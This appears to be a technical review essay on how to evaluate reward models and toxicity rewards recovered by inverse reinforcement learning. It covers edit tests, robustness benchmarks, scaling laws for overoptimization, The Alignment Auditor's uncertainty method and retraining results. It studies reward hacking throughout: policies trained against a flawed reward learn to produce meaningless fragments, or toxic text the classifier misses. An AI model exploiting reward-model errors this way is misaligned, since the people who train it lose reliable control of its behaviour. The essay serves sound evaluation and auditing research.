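| Edit | Reference | 70M good | 410M good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult removed from the comment about Fatal1ty's Wikipage | 1.28 → 4.13 | 1.37 → 1.39 | −8.74 → −2.27 |
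| Abuse added to a comment about a medieval tsar | 5.19 → −1.92 | 15.87 → 1.77 | 16.02 → −9.58 |
| Abuse added to a comment about Serb property in Zadar | 2.42 → −3.14 | 11.50 → 0.77 | 11.04 → −18.43 |
| Polite notice about deleting a page reworded | 5.21 → 5.28 | 14.29 → 6.62 | 18.28 → 7.75 |
| Abusive comment put in a different word order | −3.23 → −3.20 | −0.87 → −1.18 | −40.66 → −24.09 |

Joselowitz and colleagues conclude that the good models respond correctly to toxicity, giving negative rewards when toxic words are added. This is true of the 410M model, but the 70M model's scores fell sharply in both cases and still stayed above zero, so it flagged neither abusive version. Raising its cut-off to the 5.6 estimated earlier would make it flag both.

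Changing the cut-off can't remove the difference between the models in the first row, because removing the insult raised the reference's score by 2.85 points and the 70M model's by only 0.02. The word that made the comment toxic evidently had almost no effect on the 70M model's score.

In the last two rows, rewording the polite notice hardly moved the reference's score, but it lowered the 70M model's score by 7.7 points and the 410M model's by 10.5. Those drops equal 77 and 41 per cent of the gap between each model's average scores for toxic and non-toxic comments. Both recovered models must respond to some feature of the wording that has little effect on the reference's score. This also weakens the evidence from the added abuse, because those edits rewrote most of the comment, and the rewriting may have caused some of the fall in score.

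The two models from failed training runs hardly reacted to any edit. The 410M poor model's scores stayed between 192 and 193 throughout.

Ten edits are too few to estimate how often the models diverge from the reference. A larger test could make small changes to hundreds of comments, one at a time, and measure how well the resulting changes in the two models' scores correlate. A stricter approach is to plant a known cue, as a test of the Alignment Auditor did with keywords.

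### Larger tests with reworded texts

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of change, five to the prompt (such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link) and five to the responses (such as synonyms, translation or a longer version). For each preference pair, it calculated the Bradley–Terry probability of the preferred response before and after the change. It divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size, and used random sign flips to test whether the drop could be due to chance.

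On general chat, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms reduced that of 20. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed on both prompt and response changes, but by the significance marks in their table, 15 failed on both and 22 on at least one.

Models with similar benchmark results can be affected very differently by the same changes. Two reward models from Skywork, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.1, ranked in RewardBench's top ten in January 2025. The Gemma model had no significant drop on any of the ten changes, while the Llama model had significant drops on six. The Gemma model is also more than three times as large, so the base model may not be the only cause of the difference.

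A drop in confidence doesn't necessarily reverse a preference, and some synonyms may have made a response worse. The test also uses pairs, so it can't show how many single texts would cross a toxicity cut-off. Zang and colleagues found that, across ten reward models, higher measured risk went with worse results when they trained a language model on altered texts, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they had chosen five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

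### Single words

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with most of the context removed. Ten leading models scored every entry in their vocabularies, about 128,000 to 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Two models from the same developer gave their highest and lowest scores to very different entries. The one built on Gemma scored "love" and "wonder" near the top, and its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words about violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, and most of its lowest-scoring entries were fragments of computer code. A filter that flagged the twenty lowest-scoring entries would catch mostly offensive words with the Gemma model and mostly harmless code with the Llama model.

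The researchers also had the models rank 7,530 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked by choosing between two at a time. The average tau between two reward models was 0.55, so they ordered about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. The average tau between the models and people was only 0.29. Christian and colleagues conclude that developers can't treat similarly trained reward models as interchangeable.

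The two models above agreed in giving very low scores to words for minority groups, perhaps because such words appear often in the rejected responses of safety data. This is probably an error, and a tested model and its reference could easily share it.

Some of the differences date from before preference training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Gemma and Llama models above had learned from the same preference data. In a wider comparison, Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher than Llama-based models did, while Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher. The original language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave those words. A recovered reward model built on one language model may therefore differ from a reference built on another, even if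 both learn from identical choices.

### Why one test set cannot single out a reward

All of these tests are limited by non-identifiability, meaning that many reward functions fit the same choices. Suppose every toxic comment in a test set contains both a swear word and the word "you", and no harmless comment contains either. One model starts each comment at a score of 1 and subtracts 2 if it contains a swear word. Another does the same for "you". The two models give every comment in the set the same score, so flags, tau, EPIC and STARC all show perfect agreement. But the first model gives "Thank you for fixing the page" a score of 1, and the second gives it −1.

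Better measures of agreement can't solve this, because the test set contains no text on which the models differ. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example involving an agent's behaviour. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so the mistake doesn't show until A becomes unavailable and the agent chooses C instead of B. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend calculating EPIC over a broad range of plausible situations.

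Patel and colleagues argue that their method reduces the ambiguity, and they prove that requiring a larger gap on failure pairs leaves a smaller set of possible weights. For the max-margin loss, however, the smaller set still allows every ranking that the larger one did. If some weights rank every pair correctly with a gap of at least 1, doubling them gives gaps of at least 2. Any reward that met the old requirement can meet the new one once its scores are multiplied by a large enough number, which changes neither its ranking nor its STARC distance. The stricter requirement therefore removes only copies of rewards with smaller scores, though it may still change which reward the training finds in practice.

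More informative data could help more. Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which a toxic completion had become non-toxic, and the recovered rewards were closer to the reference when that share was higher. When such pairs were scarce, all the methods did worse, and the new method sometimes did worse than the standard ones.

Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety among their eight versions of the 70M model as a strength. They suggest that a developer could choose the version that suits the task, or combine several to reduce uncertainty. Patel and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on that earlier paper, treat the same variety as an obstacle to recovering the true reward.

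The earlier view makes sense for someone building a filter, who can test the candidates and keep the most useful one. It makes much less sense for an audit, because choosing the candidate that best matches the auditor's own preferences wouldn't show what the developer prefers. An auditor could instead report where the candidates disagree, since the data clearly leave the reward undetermined for those texts. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the data determine the reward, because all eight candidates came from one training run and used the same frozen representation of the text.

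## Whether agreement on a test set carries over to training

Researchers choose the texts in a test set before they see the reward model's scores. In training, the language model writes new texts and shifts towards those that score highest. If the reward model overrates a kind of text that rarely appears in the test set, training can make that kind of text common.

Suppose a language model writes a meaningless fragment once in every 1,000 responses, and the reward model scores these fragments above everything else. A test set of 500 responses has a 61 per cent chance of containing no fragments and so missing the problem. But if a developer generates 1,000 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, that response has a 63 per cent chance of being a fragment. Reinforcement learning can have an even larger effect. If the fragments score 10 points more than other responses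 and the weight of the drift penalty, β, is 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies their odds by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises their share of responses from 0.1 to 96 per cent.

For a toxicity classifier, the fragment might not count as an error. It isn't toxic, so the reward model is correct not to flag it, and the reference model wouldn't flag it either. The score doesn't measure whether a text makes sense, and only the drift penalty discourages the language model from writing nonsense.

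### Gold reward models

Measuring this effect would take a very large number of human labels, so researchers often use a large reward model instead of people. They treat this reference model, called the "gold" reward model, as correct by definition. It labels the preference pairs and later scores the trained language model's responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In both cases, the gold model's score rose and then fell as they optimised harder against the smaller model.

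Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the response probabilities have moved from those of the original language model. The gold score, starting from zero, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight on the drift penalty. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well. In their experiments, adding a drift penalty to the reinforcement learning made training stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance.

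Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. If the reward is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing texts with higher rewards always raises the average gold score. Some of the gain in reward is just noise, and the share that is real equals the gold score's variance divided by the reward's total variance. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate this share to pairwise accuracy. They solve their equation numerically, but it also has a simple exact form:

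real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

About 21 per cent of the gain is real when accuracy is 65 per cent, half when it is 75 per cent, and about 90 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If reward models made only this kind of error, pairwise accuracy would be enough to predict the results of training. The fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores shows that their reward models also made other kinds of error, or that the noise was not normally distributed.

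More preference data allow more optimisation, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. It implies that once the comparisons are the limiting factor, increasing them from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Allowing more drift without adding data brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

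The logarithm comes from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold score. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of m such scores grows roughly as √(2 log m). A real reward model generalizes from comparisons between some responses to other responses. The simplified model leaves this out, so the close fit to real data is somewhat surprising.

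### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as imperfect copies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold score from optimising against the copy with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this relative gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Copies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

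Calibration was a much worse predictor. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error correlated with the results at only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

The evidence is mixed for real reward models, which differ in more than the number of wrong labels in their training data. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine public reward models to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the resulting chatbots. Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences was the best predictor of these votes, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.95.

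Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Chatbots trained with the two Skywork reward models, which had ranked in the benchmark's top ten, were rated 1173 and 1176, slightly below the starting chatbot's 1178. The chatbot trained with the best reward model in the experiment was rated 1216.

Malik and colleagues found a similar problem with RewardBench 2 when they trained language models with PPO. They used six reward models built on versions of the language model being trained. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the results of the language models trained with them differed by less than one point. Reward models built on other language models, or trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but worse in PPO.

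Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found even weaker correlations in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used ArmoRM as the gold model. The correlation between accuracy and the increase in gold score was below 0.4 for every language model, and in some cases negative. Wen and colleagues probably found stronger correlations because their reward models differed mainly in the amount of label noise, which affects accuracy directly.

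### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model can rank every text correctly and still be a poor training signal if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the reward varies little among the responses the language model is likely to write. In their experiments, they compressed the scores of a gold reward without changing their order. The compressed reward had a pairwise accuracy of 100 per cent and a Kendall's tau of 1 with the gold reward, but it improved the language model more slowly than reward models with accuracies of about 60 to 75 per cent.

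The increase in gold score after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a fixed data set. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model, and the experiment had only a handful of reward models. Accuracy mattered more later in training, because less accurate reward models reached their limit sooner and could then make the language model worse.

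Razin and colleagues also compared reward models' accuracy on fixed texts with their accuracy on the language model's own responses. A reward model trained only on fixed texts ranked 76 per cent of fixed-text pairs correctly, but only 59 per cent of pairs written by the language model. Another, trained only on the language model's responses, ranked 63 per cent of fixed-text pairs and 66 per cent of the language model's pairs correctly. The first model would therefore lead by 13 percentage points in a test on fixed texts, although the second is more accurate on the texts it would score in training.

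Even errors on the language model's own responses don't all do the same harm. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, a response's log-odds change at a rate that depends on

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and every other response has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818. Multiplying each response's probability by how far its reward exceeds the average gives 0.162 for the mediocre response (0.1 × 1.618) and 0.0018 for the best one (0.001 × 1.818). Training therefore pushes the mediocre response up 89 times as hard and can get stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would help training by avoiding this problem.

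Other errors make almost no difference to training, such as a wrong score for a text the language model almost never writes, unless the score is high enough to make the text common. Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the language model's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

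### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether recovered rewards work as training signals. Their method infers a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single reward. Each reward is again a weighted sum of the numbers in a frozen language model's representation of a text. Each weight starts with a normal distribution centred on zero. The data are pairs of completions from before and after detoxification, as in Patel and colleagues' experiment. Bayes' rule shifts the distribution towards weights that make the observed pairs more probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Bou and colleagues approximate the result with a separate normal distribution for each weight.

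They split the pairs into five equal rounds, and the distribution after each round becomes the starting point for the next. They measure the remaining uncertainty with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It falls as the data narrow down the weights.

The final reward classified texts better when it used a larger language model's representation:

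| | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| F1 on single texts | 75.1% | 84.7% |
| Calibration error on pairs | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Calibration error on single texts | 9.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Brier score on pairs | 0.053 | 0.056 |

The paper says that calibration generally improves with size, but in this comparison that is true only of single texts. More seriously, the pairwise Brier scores are too low to match the reported accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so each prediction on the wrong side of 50 per cent adds at least 0.25 to the total before averaging. The smaller model got 24.8 per cent of pairs wrong, so its Brier score should be at least 0.062, but the paper reports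 0.053. The larger model's score is also slightly too low. The accuracy and the Brier scores must therefore describe different predictions, perhaps because Bou and colleagues adjusted the probabilities before calculating the Brier scores. It would be unwise to rely on the pairwise calibration results until this is resolved.

The method did less well on a second task, recovering a reward for helpfulness. Pairwise accuracy was about 73 per cent and AUROC on single texts was 0.70 with both language models.

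### One round and five rounds

Bou and colleagues also compared a single-round version of the reward with the five-round version, using the 1-billion-parameter model:

| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| F1 on single texts | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about the reward of a single text | 0.127 | 0.068 |

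The pairwise accuracies and F1 scores are almost the same, but the remaining uncertainty is very different. The log-determinant exaggerates this difference because it adds up small changes in many weights. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's representation, the average weight's variance is only about 29 per cent lower with five rounds. The uncertainty about a single text's reward is easier to interpret, and it falls by nearly half.

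Bou and colleagues then used the average reward from each round to train the original language model with PPO. With the first-round reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training was unstable, and the final toxicity was higher than with the later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, the outputs were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier.

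The evidence for fluency is a small set of sample completions, some of them odd. One prompt was about a project meant "to get back at" certain men. After training with the second-round reward, the model continued it by praising a charity that helps girls in India. The completion is fluent and not toxic, but it has little to do with the prompt.

The table and the training results together don't show that two rewards with the same test accuracy had opposite effects in training, because the single-round reward in the table may not be the first-round reward used in PPO. The text mentions the two together but never says they are the same, and "single round" could also mean that Bou and colleagues fitted all the pairs at once.

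The published results suggest that the first-round reward and the single-round reward in the table are different rewards. Bou and colleagues report that pairwise accuracy rose over the five rounds and ended at 0.752, so the first-round reward should have scored lower than that, but the single-round reward scored 0.760. The table might come from a separate run, or the accuracy might have varied by chance. Either way, the table is not good evidence about the test accuracy of the reward that failed.

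The number of rounds also can't matter in itself, because with exact calculations, updating on five batches in turn gives the same distribution as updating on all the data at once. The first-round reward used in PPO was fitted to only a fifth of the pairs, so the simplest explanation for its failure is that it had too little data. If the single-round reward in the table was fitted to all the pairs, its greater uncertainty must come from the approximation, perhaps because five rounds also mean five times as many fitting steps.

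PPO used only the average of each reward distribution, so high uncertainty didn't directly cause the bad text, though it could warn an auditor that a reward is unreliable. The average rewards for the language model's new outputs must have differed.

### The planted-keyword test

Bou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty can give such a warning. They added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and checked which signal best distinguished those prompts' outputs from the others.

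| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier's output | about 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Average recovered reward | about 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Variance of the recovered reward | about 0.86 to 0.88 |

The variance was clearly the best signal, whether the keywords marked 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the outputs. It also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can detect when its reward is unreliable.

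However, much of that correlation follows from the formula. When a reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights are independent, the reward's variance is the sum of each squared feature multiplied by the variance of its weight. Bou and colleagues had standardised the features to average zero over the training data, so a text with features far from that average almost automatically gets a high variance. The test shows that the method can detect unusual text, which is useful during training because the language model may start to write such text. But a simple measure of distance from the training data might have detected it just as well, and the test doesn't show that the reward depends on the planted keywords.

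### Retraining with good and poor recovered rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues also used their recovered rewards to train the language models again. The table shows the percentage of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts, with the spread over 15 random seeds.

| Language model | Before training | Original classifier | Good recovered reward | Poor recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.38 | 6.71 ± 0.37 | 6.15 ± 1.02 | 16.51 ± 3.24 |
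| 410M | 23.65 | 22.16 ± 1.16 | 22.29 ± 0.55 | 23.60 ± 0.46 |

For the 70M model, the good recovered reward cut toxicity by 6.2 points, about six times the spread. It beat the original classifier by 0.6 points, which is within the spread, so the data don't support the paper's claim of a significant improvement. The poor reward raised toxicity by 4.1 points, slightly more than its spread of 3.2, and left it 10.4 points higher than the good one did.

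For the 410M model, the good recovered reward cut toxicity by 1.4 points, which is about 2.5 times its spread and about as much as the original classifier did. The poor reward left toxicity unchanged. The 1.3-point gap between the good and poor rewards is more than twice either spread, but small in practical terms.

If the spreads are standard deviations, the averages over 15 seeds are nearly four times as precise as single runs. In that case, the increase in toxicity with the 70M poor reward is unlikely to be chance, but the good reward's lead over the original classifier is still borderline. The mean toxicity scores from the same experiment are less favourable. The 70M model's score fell from 0.157 to 0.127 with the good reward, but the spread was 0.058.

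Toxicity fell much more with the 70M good reward than with the 410M one, even though the 410M reward was ten points more accurate on the Jigsaw test comments at a cut-off of zero. The original classifier shows the same contrast between the two language models, so the difference probably comes from the language models or their training settings rather than the quality of the recovered rewards.

The 70M poor reward's scores were all very high, but PPO responds mainly to differences between scores, so a high average alone should not teach a language model to be more toxic. The increase in toxicity after retraining therefore suggests that this reward scored toxic comments higher than harmless ones, and that the published class averages are in the wrong order, as they appear to be for the good models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because such large rewards could also have disrupted the training.

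In Patel and colleagues' experiment, retraining also brought toxicity fairly close to the level reached with the original reward. All these recovery studies used language models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Bou and colleagues' sample outputs came from one with 1 billion. A larger language model might exploit weaknesses in a recovered reward that these models didn't. Gao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited their reward models no more than one with 1.2 billion did.

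### Filtering and counting

A reward model used to clean a corpus or count toxic comments on a forum scores texts that people wrote without trying to get a high reward. For these uses, classification error on a representative sample is the right measure, and the weaknesses that appear in training may not matter. Training with Razin and colleagues' squeezed reward was slow, but with a suitable cut-off that reward would flag the same texts as the gold reward.

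Best-of-n sampling falls between filtering and training, because it selects high-scoring texts but doesn't change the language model. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, however small the gaps between its scores. With an imperfect reward model, sampling with a large n can still select rare texts that the reward model wrongly scores highly, as in the example with the fragments.

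Filtering can have the same problem if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring texts, or if people learn to write posts that get past the filter. The developer can check for this by labelling a sample of the texts that pass. Counting becomes unreliable when a researcher uses the same classifier to train a language model and then to measure its toxicity. Training favours toxic texts that the classifier misses over those it catches, so the measured rate is likely to be too low.
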